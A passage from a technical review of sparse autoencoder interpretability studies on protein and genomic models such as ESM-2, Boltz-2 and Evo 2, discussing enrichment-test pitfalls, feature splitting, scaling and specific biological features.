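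The same concern applies to genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viral DNA inside bacterial genomes), also tests an Evo 2 feature that the model's developers had associated with prophages. The feature was cleanly active in prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere.

### Testing a list of genes for enrichment

A single-cell feature comes with a list of genes instead of marked positions, so researchers usually score it with an enrichment test. For each feature's top 20 genes, Kendiukhov used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of drawing at least h members of a gene set by chance:

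p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i = h, …, n

N is the number of genes that could have appeared in the list (the background), K is the number of those genes that belong to the set, and n is the length of the list. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The choice of background can determine the result. The table below gives the p-value for the overlap between a list of 20 genes and a pathway with 200 members, half of which the cells express.

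| Background | Pathway genes in the background | Hits expected by chance | p for three hits | p for five hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 genes | 200 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| The 2,000 genes that the cells express | 100 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Three hits are unremarkable against the expressed genes. They look very unlikely against the whole genome because it includes genes that the cells don't express, which never reach the model and so could not have appeared on the list.

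Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove the error caused by using the wrong background. Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false matches to 5%. If only one of 5,000 gene sets matched, its p-value would have to be 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001 or less. Three hits miss that threshold with either background, but five hits meet it when the background is the whole genome and miss it when the background is the expressed genes.

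Kendiukhov doesn't state which background the tests used. Each cell expressed an average of 2,028 genes. Different cells express partly different genes, so the right background for the whole sample is larger than that, but probably well below 20,000.

Very small gene sets cause a different problem, because two genes can be enough to label a feature. Claye and colleagues calculate that an average Gene Ontology process includes only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT takes as input. If a process includes four of those genes, finding two of them in a list of 20 genes gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Related processes also share genes, so one real overlap can produce several labels. Kendiukhov's 43,241 labelled Geneformer features have 336,067 matches in total, or nearly eight each.

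Claye and colleagues tried to improve the gene list. For a cell that strongly activates a feature, they found the most similar cells that do not activate it. They then replaced the first cell's expression values with those of the similar cells, one gene at a time, and recorded how much the feature's activation changed. They ranked the genes by the size of this effect and tested whether the genes in each Gene Ontology process clustered at the top. This helps to separate genes that drive the feature from genes that merely accompany it, but it can't fill gaps in the Gene Ontology.

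A matched control would address several of these problems. For each feature, a researcher could draw 1,000 random lists of 20 genes and run the same tests and correction on them. The random lists should match the feature's list in expression level, because highly expressed genes are concentrated in a few processes, such as making proteins, and a feature that tracked only high expression would match those processes. They should also contain genes with similar numbers of annotations, since a gene with hundreds of database entries has many more chances to match something. Gene-set size needs a separate control, in which each matching set is compared with random sets that have the same number of genes in the background. If half of the features receive a label but 40% of the matched random lists do too, most of the labels are not evidence that the features follow biology.

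Base composition causes the equivalent problem for DNA. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five interpretability methods, none of them an SAE, on models trained to predict where transcription factors bind. They compared the positions each method highlighted with experimentally validated binding sites. For CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was more than half in the model they present in detail. For SP1, which binds in DNA rich in G and C, and TBP, which binds in DNA rich in A and T, nearly all overlaps were close to zero.

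Zhou and colleagues conclude that background composition confounded the explanations. The models may also have relied on composition. The unbound sequences in their training data matched the bound ones in length and chromosome, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention matching them for composition. Either way, scoring an SAE feature fairly would require comparing binding sites with unbound DNA of the same composition.

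### Features without a label

Many features match no existing annotation. Claye and colleagues found that nearly half of their features had no interpretation from either an enrichment test or an immunologist. The immunologist judged a sample without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. An unlabelled feature may represent undescribed biology or known biology that the database lacks. It may also mix several concepts, reflect how a laboratory collected the data, or be an arbitrary product of the SAE's training.

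A gap in the database is the easiest of these to check, and it can also affect features that do have labels. One of Simon and Zou's features marks the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. The feature was strongly active on one protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot, which counted against its precision. The InterPro database lists a Nudix motif for the same protein, so the feature was probably right. Reviewers on PREreview asked whether a standard search for similar sequences, or the automatic annotations in TrEMBL, would have supplied the missing label anyway. If so, the feature corrected an omission in Swiss-Prot but told biologists nothing they couldn't already look up. Silberg and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale and identified at least 491 missing entries in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape.

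A study of unlabelled proteins, rather than features, shows how much checking a claim of novelty requires. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* examined about 600 proteins of unknown function from viruses that infect bacteria. About 90 of them lay far from all proteins of known function in ESM-2's internal representations, and they formed small clusters, as undiscovered families might. But a search of the protein databases found near-identical sequences for 94% of the 600. Only 32 had no relative in the databases, and only seven of the 32 were among the 90 outliers. Predicted structures for the 32 revealed no new folds.

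Lindsey concludes that most of these proteins are not new. Most of their sequences are familiar, but what most of the proteins do is still unknown, because 82% of the matching database entries were themselves uncharacterised and only about 10% supplied a specific function. An unlabelled feature could likewise mark a family that is already in the databases but that nobody has explained.

If the feature is a mixture, the examples that activate it should fall into distinct groups, and a larger dictionary may split it into separate features for those groups. Silberg and colleagues used their shape comparison to show that 615 of 10,240 features were active on regions of consistent shape even in proteins without annotations, which makes a mixture less likely for those features. For single-cell models, records about each cell can reveal a technical artefact. A feature that is active almost only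 in cells from one patient or one laboratory is suspect until it appears in other data.

A failed decomposition should be unstable, so retraining the SAE is a natural test. Claye and colleagues trained SAEs on two separate collections of immune cells and paired the features whose directions were most alike. The two features in one close pair shared none of their ten most important genes, but the genes came from the same family, so comparing gene lists alone would have missed the match. A feature that recurs in this way is unlikely to be an accident of training, though it could still be an artefact that both collections share.

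Kendiukhov looked for biology in unlabelled Geneformer features by checking which other features they were active with. At layer 5, 95.3% of the unlabelled features belonged to groups of features that tend to be active together and that include labelled features. This is very weak evidence, because the groups cover 97.7% of all features at that layer, so unlabelled features were slightly less likely than average to belong to one. Kendiukhov acknowledges that membership may be nearly unavoidable. It is more informative that 2 to 3% of the unlabelled features formed clusters with similar gene lists, some of them made up of ribosomal proteins. Databases cover ribosomal proteins very thoroughly, so the enrichment test probably missed something known in those cases.

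New biology is the hardest explanation to establish because it requires an experiment as well as ruling out the other explanations. Such experiments are rare. Zhou and colleagues found that only 2.81% of 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics tested their interpretations in the laboratory, while nearly half relied on visual inspection. Simon and Zou, for example, used a feature to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars, but note that these proposals still need validation. A laboratory could mutate the proposed positions and other, equally conserved positions. If only mutations at the proposed positions stopped the enzyme from binding its sugar, the feature would have identified a binding site that no database contained.

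## What features have been found in protein models

Researchers have matched thousands of features in protein models to known sites, motifs and domains. These counts are hard to interpret because many features can match the same domain. A higher count may mean that a model represents more biology, or only that the SAE splits the same biology into more features.

### Features and neurons in a small model

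In the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, covering up to 143 of the 433 concepts. When they scored the model's own neurons the same way, they found at most 46 matching neurons per layer, covering only 15 concepts. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for predicting the effects of genetic variants, reports 2,309 features instead of 2,548 but the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

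The features matched active sites, zinc fingers, disulfide bonds (links between two cysteines), and the sequences that direct a protein to the mitochondria. Neurons matched little besides disordered regions and common domains, such as the protein kinase and ABC transporter domains.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference between features and neurons, because each SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons and so has more chances to match. As a share of all units, 25% of the features matched in the best layer, compared with 14% of the neurons. The scoring also disadvantaged neurons. Simon and Zou scaled each neuron from its minimum to its maximum and treated it as active above a threshold, so a neuron that marks a concept with an unusually low value could not match. A fairer baseline would be 10,240 random directions in the same activations. But extra units alone are not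 enough to produce matches, since SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none of the concepts.

Simon and Zou regard the gap between neurons and features as strong evidence of superposition, but the number of concepts can't establish this. A layer with 320 dimensions could give each of the 143 concepts its own perpendicular direction without lining any of them up with a neuron. The argument is stronger if the 2,548 features represent separate concepts rather than pieces of the same ones, because that many directions can't all be perpendicular in 320 dimensions.

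### One concept, many features

The best layer had about 18 matching features for every matched concept. Simon and Zou grouped features by the similarity of their directions in activation space to see how related features differ.

Simon and Zou compared three features from a group that responds to kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One feature is active on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, a segment at the enzyme's active site. The other two are active at separate places near the loop. Each feature also reached more than 0.8 of its maximum activation on the proteins that most activated the others, so the three seem to respond to the same kinds of kinase but at different positions.

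Features in other groups differ in breadth. For example, one beta-barrel feature is specific and two are general. Another group has no Swiss-Prot label but responds to glycosyltransferases, the enzymes that transfer sugars. Two of its features activate on each other's strongest examples, while another barely activates on those examples, so it probably responds to a narrower set of these enzymes.

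In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw similar divisions when they trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. They found separate features for the start of an alpha helix (a coiled segment that occurs in most proteins), for helices buried inside the protein, and for helices that meet a length criterion. They had expected a generic helix feature. These distinctions could well help ESM-2 predict missing amino acids, because the amino acids that suit a buried helix differ from those that suit an exposed one.

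The largest set of labelled features, for the 6-billion-parameter ESMC, also seems to divide some categories finely. According to Hu and colleagues, its 16,384 features include 1,938 for association with membranes, 1,431 for disorder, and 967 for stretches with an unusual mix of amino acids. Biologists distinguish far fewer than 1,431 kinds of disorder, so many of these features probably respond to disorder in a particular context, like the feature that Adams and colleagues found for asparagine in disordered regions. Others may be near-duplicates. We also can't tell from the counts how many features lack a clear meaning, because GPT-5 wrote a description for every one.

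### Families or general rules

Many of the features Adams and colleagues found each respond to a single protein family, a set of proteins with a common ancestor. One is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, bacterial enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics. It is only slightly active on similar helices in other proteins.

Adams and colleagues counted family-specific features by testing how well each feature's activation predicted whether a protein belonged to a given InterPro family. A feature counted as family-specific if its F1 score exceeded 0.7 at some threshold. They first clustered the Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity to reduce the influence of near-identical sequences, so a high score suggests that the feature also responds to distant relatives.

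Family-specific features are evidence about how ESM-2 makes its predictions. The model could store the typical sequences of each family and predict a missing amino acid from the family that fits. Or it could apply rules that hold in any protein, such as the tendency of amino acids on the buried side of a helix to be hydrophobic (water-repelling). The beta-lactamase feature fits the first explanation better, because a general rule about helices would also apply outside the family.

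The distribution of features across layers also fits that account. Family-specific features are most common in certain early-to-middle layers and become rarer later. Features that span long stretches of the protein follow a similar pattern, while those that mark short stretches are more common in later layers. Early layers might identify the family, and later layers might use it to choose the amino acid at each position. Adams and colleagues make a compatible suggestion, that short, specific features may suit the final calculation of the output. The distribution is only indirect evidence, though, because it doesn't show that later layers use the family features.

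Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they reduced k, the number of SAE features that can be active at once, and when they enlarged the SAE's dictionary. They suggest that protein family is one of the most salient signals for reconstructing the activations, so the SAE still represents it when few features can be active.

Sparsity could also create family-specific features out of general ones. Suppose that ESM-2 represents a position in the central helix of a beta-lactamase as the sum of four general properties: it is in a helix, buried, close to an active site, and part of an enzyme. An SAE with a separate feature for each property needs four active features to reconstruct this activation. If it instead learns a single feature for the sum, it needs only one, which leaves three of its k active features for other information. Combining features this way helps more when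 k is small, and a larger dictionary has more room for combined features. The SAE would then contain a beta-lactamase feature even though ESM-2 represented only general properties.

Some features seem to be general. Adams and colleagues describe one that is active on disordered regions across many families, and Simon and Zou's matches include disulfide bonds, which occur in many unrelated proteins. Parsan, Yang and Yang, in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a feature that closely follows hydrophobicity. It was in the innermost group of a Matryoshka SAE. That group had only about 20 of the 10,240 features, so it had to capture broad properties. But hydrophobicity depends mostly on which amino acid is present, so this feature may do little more than group the 20 amino acids.

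Enzymes that independently evolved the same chemistry would provide a better test of whether a model has learned a chemical rule or stored individual protein families. Trypsin and subtilisin both cut proteins using the same three kinds of catalytic amino acid, but they have different folds and no known common ancestor. Swiss-Prot assigns them to separate domains, peptidase S1 and peptidase S8, and Simon and Zou found features matching each domain. A feature active on the catalytic amino acids of both enzymes, but not on other conserved positions, would be evidence of a chemical rule. Separate features for the two enzymes would fit stored families better.

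Another way to reduce the influence of family is to study a model of only one kind of protein. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an SAE for a model fine-tuned to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, small antibody fragments derived from camels and their relatives. Features that correlated with a high melting temperature captured disulfide bonds and the VHH tetrad, four positions that help to distinguish nanobodies from ordinary antibodies. Since all the proteins are nanobodies, these features can't be separating one broad family from another, though they might separate subgroups of nanobodies. Experts had to interpret the features by hand.

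Function and family are harder to separate in a representation of a whole protein. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on ESM-2 at both the amino-acid and whole-protein levels, and compared the features with Gene Ontology terms. According to MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the SAE spread information from 480 neurons over 20,000 nodes, and the team used Claude to analyse the result.

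Researchers usually represent a whole protein by averaging the vectors of its amino acids. The average discards position, so a feature at this level can indicate that a protein is of a kind that has a binding site, but not where the site is. The average for a protein with a kinase domain, a zinc finger and a disordered tail also contains a trace of all three. A sparse code for such averages will tend to capture combinations of parts that often occur together, and these combinations often follow protein families. A match between a feature and a Gene Ontology term such as "kinase activity" may therefore reflect the function or just the families that perform it.

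### Whether larger models represent more concepts

Parsan and colleagues compared the smallest ESM-2 with the 3-billion-parameter version, using an SAE for each with 20,480 features, of which 100 could be active at once. The table below compares their results with Simon and Zou's. Both teams required an F1 score above 0.5 and counted recall per domain. Parsan and colleagues counted feature-concept pairs, so a feature that matched two concepts counted twice.

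| Study, model and type of SAE | Concepts matched | Matching features or pairs | Matches per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, 8 million parameters, L1 | 143 of 433 (33%) | 2,548 | 18 |
| Parsan and colleagues, 8 million, TopK | 95 of 476 (20%) | 844 | 9 |
| Parsan and colleagues, 8 million, Matryoshka | 72 of 476 (15%) | 287 | 4 |
| Parsan and colleagues, 3 billion, TopK | 233 of 476 (49%) | 2,461 | 11 |
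| Parsan and colleagues, 3 billion, Matryoshka | 233 of 476 (49%) | 2,677 | 11 |

In Parsan and colleagues' results, the larger model matched more concepts and had more matches per concept. With TopK SAEs, it matched 2.5 times as many concepts but had only 1.2 times as many matches for each, so most of the growth came from additional concepts. With Matryoshka SAEs, the factors were 3.2 and 2.9, so dividing concepts more finely contributed almost as much as adding new ones.

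The settings probably put the small model at a disadvantage. Its SAEs could use 100 active features for 320 dimensions, or nearly one for every three, which is hardly sparse. The larger model has 2,560 dimensions, so its SAEs could use only about one for every 26. Simon and Zou, who chose the best of 20 SAEs for each layer, matched 33% of their concepts in the same small model. Against that result, the larger model's advantage falls to a factor of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different protein samples and slightly different concept lists.

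The larger model's advantage is probably real. In a revised version of their preprint, Simon and Zou report that the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 captures substantially more concepts than the smallest model. InterPLM's model card, *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, lists 10,240 features for each SAE, the same number as for the small model, so a larger dictionary can't explain the increase. In Parsan and colleagues' comparison, most of the new concepts fell well short of the threshold in the small model. The median F1 score of each concept's best feature was around 0.4 in the larger model but below 0.1 in the smaller one.

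Domains make up just over half of the concept list but nearly nine tenths of the additional concepts. With TopK SAEs, the number of matched domains rose from 72 to 195 out of 256, while short motifs rose only from 3 to 5 out of 37. One would expect this if a larger model used its extra parameters mainly to store patterns from more families. The scoring may also contribute, since recall per domain favours long labels.

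Some of the additional concepts could still be finer divisions of something that the small model represents. A small model might have one feature for several related domains, which would score poorly on each of them, while a larger model might have a separate feature for each. To check, a researcher could take every concept that only the larger model's features match and look in the small model for a broader feature that is active at the same positions. A fair test would require the two SAEs to have comparable sparsity. Parsan and colleagues studied only two sizes of ESM-2 and note that a broader range could show whether the gains level off.

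### Structure predictors

The 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 supplies the input for ESMFold, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Parsan and colleagues tested whether an SAE preserved the information that ESMFold needs. ESMFold normally uses every layer of ESM-2, but they kept only layer 36 and replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

When a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaced layer 36 of ESM-2, the structures ESMFold predicted differed from the experimental ones by 3.2 ångströms on average, compared with 2.9 with the original layer and 15.1 with no information from ESM-2. As few as 8 to 32 active features per amino acid gave reasonable structures. The sample was only 17 proteins and relatively easy, since it left out long proteins and those that ESMFold predicted badly. The features come from ESM-2, the language model that feeds ESMFold, and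 Parsan and colleagues did not examine the part of ESMFold that builds the structure.

An SAE for the structure-building part of a model also has to handle activations for pairs of tokens. Boltz-2, which predicts the structures of proteins together with ligands (the molecules that bind to them), keeps a vector for each token and another for every pair of tokens, so a complex with 300 tokens has 90,000 pair vectors. If every pair had its own set of active features, they would be very hard to analyse, and a concept spread across both kinds of vector would be easy to miss.

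Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, use one set of features per token to reconstruct both kinds of vector. They treat the pair vectors as a table with a row and a column for each token. A singular value decomposition, which extracts the main patterns in a table of numbers, summarises the token's role as a row and as a column. The encoder receives this summary together with the token's own vector and produces the features hᵢ for token i. The decoder then computes

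ŝᵢ = A hᵢ + a

ẑᵢⱼ = P hᵢ + Q hⱼ + p

where ŝᵢ is the reconstructed vector for token i and ẑᵢⱼ is the reconstructed vector for the pair of tokens i and j. A, P and Q are learned matrices, and a and p are learned offsets. P holds what each feature contributes when its token comes first in the pair, and Q what it contributes when its token comes second.

This design keeps the number of features manageable, but it limits what they can express about pairs. Because each pair vector is a sum of two separate contributions, any four tokens satisfy

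ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ = ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂

PairSAE can represent that a token takes part in contacts, but it cannot fully represent which partner the token touches. This is a serious limitation for interpreting a structure predictor. Suppose one entry of the pair vector is 1 when two tokens touch and 0 when they don't. Token 1 touches token 2 and token 3 touches token 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 3 doesn't touch 2. The entries for the two touching pairs then add up to 2, and the entries for the other two pairs add up to 0. PairSAE can't reproduce these values because it forces the two sums to be equal.

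SAE features from Boltz-2 match many annotations of single tokens. Migliorini and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features at two layers of the model and scored them against UniProt annotations. The share of concepts with an F1 score of at least 0.5 was 53.2% at the earlier layer and 49.6% at the later one, compared with 19.7% for neurons in the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. These figures are based on recall per complex. With recall per token, which is stricter, the shares fall to 29.1%, 24.0% and 0.8%, so almost all of the ESM-2 neurons' matches depend on the more lenient measure.

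Neither set of numbers shows that Boltz-2 represents more concepts than ESM-2, because the comparison is between SAE features in Boltz-2 and neurons in ESM-2. Simon and Zou found a large gap between features and neurons even within a single model, so SAE features from the same ESM-2 would be a better baseline.

Examples include features for disulfide bonds, with an F1 score of 0.81 per complex, and for proteins that cross membranes, with 0.65. Another feature scored 0.93 on protease active sites shared by two protein chains. In HIV protease, for example, two identical chains each supply half of the active site. This arrangement is typical of proteases from HIV and related viruses, so the feature may respond to that family rather than to shared active sites in general.

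Boltz-2 differs from a protein language model mainly in handling ligands, and its ligand features remain largely unnamed. Migliorini and colleagues looked for the features that best predicted Boltz-2's estimates of how strongly a ligand binds. Most of the top ten were active on ligands, for which few annotations exist.

Many features can also be unclear even when a high share of concepts are matched. In Jedryszek and Crook's test of the earlier Boltz-1, only 17 of 141 features had a recognisable pattern. Migliorini and colleagues instead measured the share of concepts with at least one matching feature. By that measure, a few hundred good features could cover half of a concept list even if the other 16,000 were uninterpretable.

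### Features trained on annotations

Annotations can also guide training, as they did when Liu and colleagues trained ProtSAE. According to *ProtSAE* (2025), the method also draws on expert knowledge about proteins, forces features to activate and rescales them. It aims to learn meaningful features without making the reconstruction less accurate. This could be a practical answer to concepts splitting across features, since a user who wants to find or change one concept would prefer a single designated feature to 18 partial ones.

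Liu and colleagues report that ProtSAE's features are more biologically relevant and interpretable than those of earlier methods. But annotations guide ProtSAE's training, so agreement with them is less informative than it would be for an ordinary SAE. If an ordinary SAE has a zinc-finger feature, zinc fingers must stand out in the activations without supervision, because neither the SAE nor the protein model was given that label. The same feature in ProtSAE shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, which a probe could also show.

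Testing on new proteins can show whether ProtSAE has memorised the labels of its training proteins. But any good classifier should pass that test, so it doesn't remove this difference.

*PLM-eXplain* avoids some of this ambiguity by separating known from unknown information. Its adapter splits a protein model's vectors into a part that contains hand-crafted, interpretable properties and a compressed remainder. Researchers chose the properties in the first part, so they aren't discoveries. Anything new would have to be in the remainder, which has no labels.

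Withholding some concepts would give ProtSAE a more independent test. Researchers could guide its training with 300 concepts, withhold another 100, and compare how well ProtSAE and an ordinary SAE of the same size match the withheld ones. If ProtSAE did better on the withheld concepts as well, the guidance would have improved the dictionary as a whole. If it did better only on the 300, the guidance would mainly have attached labels to selected features. The two sets of concepts should not overlap, since guidance on "kinase domain" would almost certainly help with "ATP-binding site in a kinase".

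Mutation experiments could test features without using annotations as the answer. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports such a test on SAE features that were matched to annotations only after training. For each mutation, it counts the positions where a concept feature's activation falls below its level in the unmutated protein. Mutations that lowered the feature's activation at more positions caused a greater loss of function in laboratory measurements, although the SAEs had received no mutation data. Researchers could run the same test on ProtSAE's features, and a positive result would be independent evidence if the measurements had not been used to make the annotations that guided ProtSAE's training.

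## What features have been found in genomic models

A genome's DNA sequence contains genes, the signals that regulate them, information about the structure of the proteins they encode, and the remains of old viral infections. Brixi and colleagues looked for features of all these kinds in Evo 2. In their February 2025 preprint, they wrote that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". In the version published in *Nature* in March 2026, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, they wrote more cautiously of "representations associated with biological features".

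The caution is appropriate because the evidence consists largely of examples. In the main text of the preprint, Brixi and colleagues give feature numbers and show activations along chosen stretches of DNA, but they do not report F1 scores. Goodfire says it also checked many of the features against known concepts on a large scale, using the domain-adjusted F1 that Simon and Zou introduced.

### Genes, RNA and protein structure in Evo 2

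The table below lists the main features that Brixi and colleagues identify by number. For each feature, the last column gives a simple pattern that could produce the same activity.

| Feature | Where it is most active | Simple pattern that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| f/15680 | Human coding regions and bacterial genes | The three-nucleotide rhythm of codons |
| f/28339 | Human introns | Non-coding DNA soon after an exon |
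| f/1050 | The first bases of a human exon after an intron | The letters that end nearly every intron |
| f/25666 | The last base of a human exon before an intron | A short sequence common at the ends of exons |
| f/24278 | Human coding DNA just after a severe mutation | Any very improbable sequence |
| f/19746 | Viral DNA in bacterial genomes | DNA that is hard to predict from its surroundings |

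The coding feature works in both humans and bacteria. Bacterial genes rarely have introns, and different signals mark their starts, so the feature can't depend on introns or start signals. Codons are the main thing human and bacterial genes share.

The end of an exon is harder for Evo 2 to detect than the start, because the model uses only the preceding sequence. Nearly all introns begin with GT and end with AG. At the first base of an exon, Evo 2 has already processed the AG that ends the intron, so f/1050 can rely on it. But f/25666 is active on the last base of an exon, before the GT that would confirm it. Either Evo 2 predicts the intron from the wider preceding context, or f/25666 is also active at many places inside exons that resemble exon ends. A precision score would help decide between these explanations.

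Brixi and colleagues also successfully used the exon and intron features to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, since mammoth genes closely resemble those of other mammals and the training data included the human genome.

The mutation feature, f/24278, comes from a more controlled experiment. Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences and searched for features that responded, using an SAE trained only on eukaryotic DNA. The feature they found responds preferentially to frameshifts, which insert or delete nucleotides so that the cell misreads every later codon, and to mutations that create a stop codon too early. Deleting one nucleotide barely changes a gene's composition, so composition can't explain the response. The feature might instead track improbable DNA, because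 frameshifts and early stops also lower the probability that Evo 2 assigns to a sequence much more than harmless mutations do. Comparing frameshifts with other mutations that lower the probability equally would show whether the feature responds to frameshifts themselves or to improbable DNA.

Brixi and colleagues found features in Evo 2 for the genes of two kinds of RNA that the bacterium *E. coli* uses directly instead of translating into protein. Transfer RNA (tRNA) brings amino acids to the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, and ribosomal RNA (rRNA) forms much of the ribosome. The team also found features for alpha helices and beta sheets, the two most common local shapes in proteins. These features are more surprising because the shapes belong to the protein, and Evo 2 receives only DNA.

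DNA does carry clues to these shapes. Codons with T in the middle all encode hydrophobic amino acids, and a helix with one side buried in the protein has a hydrophobic amino acid every three or four positions. The gene for such a helix therefore tends to have a T in the middle of a codon every nine to twelve nucleotides. A feature could detect this spacing without representing a folded protein.

The published examples can't show whether the helix feature follows such a general rule. They come from a protein that delivers tRNA to the ribosome and from two parts of the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, with structures predicted by AlphaFold 3. These proteins are among the most conserved in bacteria, so Evo 2 could have memorized their sequences. As with the family-specific features of protein models, a convincing test would use helices from unrelated and unfamiliar proteins.

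### Viral DNA and CRISPR

Feature f/19746 is closely associated with prophages. In *E. coli*, it is active on annotated prophages, including a degraded one called CPZ-55. It is also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria keep a record of past infections. An array consists of copies of a short sequence separated by different pieces of DNA called spacers, many of which come from viruses.

This is better evidence than an overlap with prophage annotations alone. Anything common in prophages could produce that overlap, such as a gene that inserts viral DNA into the host's genome, or an unusual proportion of A and T. A spacer is only about 30 nucleotides long and contains no genes, so it shares little with a prophage besides its origin.

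Brixi and colleagues then replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, and the feature was still active. It was also active after the last repeat of the array. A scrambled spacer contains nothing viral, so the activity must depend on the surrounding repeats. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viral DNA and has not simply memorised viral sequences. The experiment does count against memorisation, but it leaves at least three simpler explanations than a concept of viral origin:

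- The feature may track DNA that is hard to predict. Spacers are nearly random given what precedes them, scrambled spacers even more so, and a prophage interrupts the host's genome with unfamiliar sequence.
- The SAE may have merged two unrelated patterns, prophages and the gaps between CRISPR repeats, into a single feature.
- The feature may respond to mobile DNA in general. Brixi and colleagues found it active on regions that the detection program geNomad does not label as viral but that contain integrases and invertases, enzymes that other mobile elements also use.

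Inserting random DNA elsewhere in a bacterial genome would test the first explanation. If the feature was inactive there but active on the same DNA between CRISPR repeats, unpredictability could not be the cause. The merger is harder to test, but training a larger SAE might show whether separate features for prophages and spacers appear.

*LAMBDA* provides the most demanding test of the feature as a prophage detector. It applies the feature to 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, with 386 annotated prophages, and smooths the feature's activity into predicted regions. It scores these predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and 0.794 for geNomad. That is impressive for one feature from an SAE trained without prophage labels,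 but geNomad is still the better choice for finding prophages.

The team suggests that the feature's results may be uneven across genomes because Evo 2 had too little training on some groups of bacteria or because the prophage signal is spread over several features. They also reviewed 305 regions outside the annotated prophages that at least two genomic models had flagged. Only 22 were likely prophages and 47 were other mobile elements, so activity outside the annotations often does not indicate a missed prophage.

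Base composition seems to explain little of Evo 2's performance on this task. *LAMBDA* shuffled the nucleotides of each test sequence, which preserves its G and C content, and the Evo 2 classifier's score fell from about 0.95 to between 0.01 and 0.12. But shuffling also destroys codons and changes the frequencies of short nucleotide sequences, so either could still explain the performance. The experiment also tested the classifier, not f/19746.

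### A systematic test on human DNA

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) evaluates features with a benchmark of human genome annotations instead of examples. SAE features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and in 26 of those 42 they had an F1 score above 0.7. In the other 16, the SAE features improved on the raw activations but were not very accurate.

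There are several possible reasons why the SAE did not do better in the remaining 13 evaluations. A dimension of the raw activations might already match the concept, so the SAE would add nothing. Evo 2 might not represent the concept at all, so both scores would be low. Or Evo 2 might represent the concept, but the SAE might miss it because it is rare, or split it into many features that each have low recall. A probe trained on all dimensions of the raw activations could identify this last case. If the probe predicted the concept well but no single SAE feature did, the problem would lie in the SAE rather than in Evo 2.

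Regulatory elements are the concepts Evo 2 is most likely to represent poorly. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*. Evolution often preserves particular amino acids at particular positions in proteins, but in regulatory DNA it mainly preserves the overall effect, which many different sequences can produce. Only a few nucleotides in regulatory DNA matter to that effect, so a model trained to predict every nucleotide learns mostly from the ones that don't. Regulatory activity also depends on cell type, which DNA alone does not specify, so any model trained only on sequence may be unable to represent a label such as "active in liver cells".

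The study also found that features from intermediate layers were especially interpretable. This seems to conflict with Goodfire's choice of a late layer, though the two teams may have looked for different concepts.

Training the SAE on several species improved the recovery of human features, plausibly because functional elements stay similar between species while the DNA around them changes, so mixed training data favours features for the elements themselves. Longer contexts also helped, since some properties can't be detected in a short stretch. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 needed 4,000 to 8,000 nucleotides of context to identify a sequence as coming from a ciliate, a single-celled organism in which only one of the three usual stop codons ends a gene.

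### Binding motifs and base composition

Researchers have found features for transcription factor motifs in nearly every genomic model they have examined. In Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues found features that activate on short sequences near the starts of human genes, and these sequences resemble known binding sites. Guan and colleagues used a dictionary of 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA and found motif features with high precision but variable recall.

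HyenaDNA also has features for single nucleotides, including one that closely follows the positions of C. These features confirm that the SAE works, but they reveal nothing that HyenaDNA has learned, because the input already contains the identity of each nucleotide.

The motif features are more interesting and also easier to misread. Suppose a feature responds only to DNA rich in G and C. The motif GGGCGG, which the transcription factor SP1 prefers, will occur by chance much more often where the feature is active. If G and C make up 40% of ordinary DNA and 70% of the DNA that activates the feature, the chance of the motif at any position is

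0.20⁶ ≈ 0.00006 in ordinary DNA

0.35⁶ ≈ 0.0018 where the feature is active

The motif is therefore about 29 times as common where the feature is active, and with enough DNA, an enrichment test would support labelling the feature as SP1 with high confidence. Repeats cause similar errors. A transposable element, a stretch of DNA that has copied itself around the genome, can carry the same motif to thousands of places, and a feature that is active on the element will match the motif.

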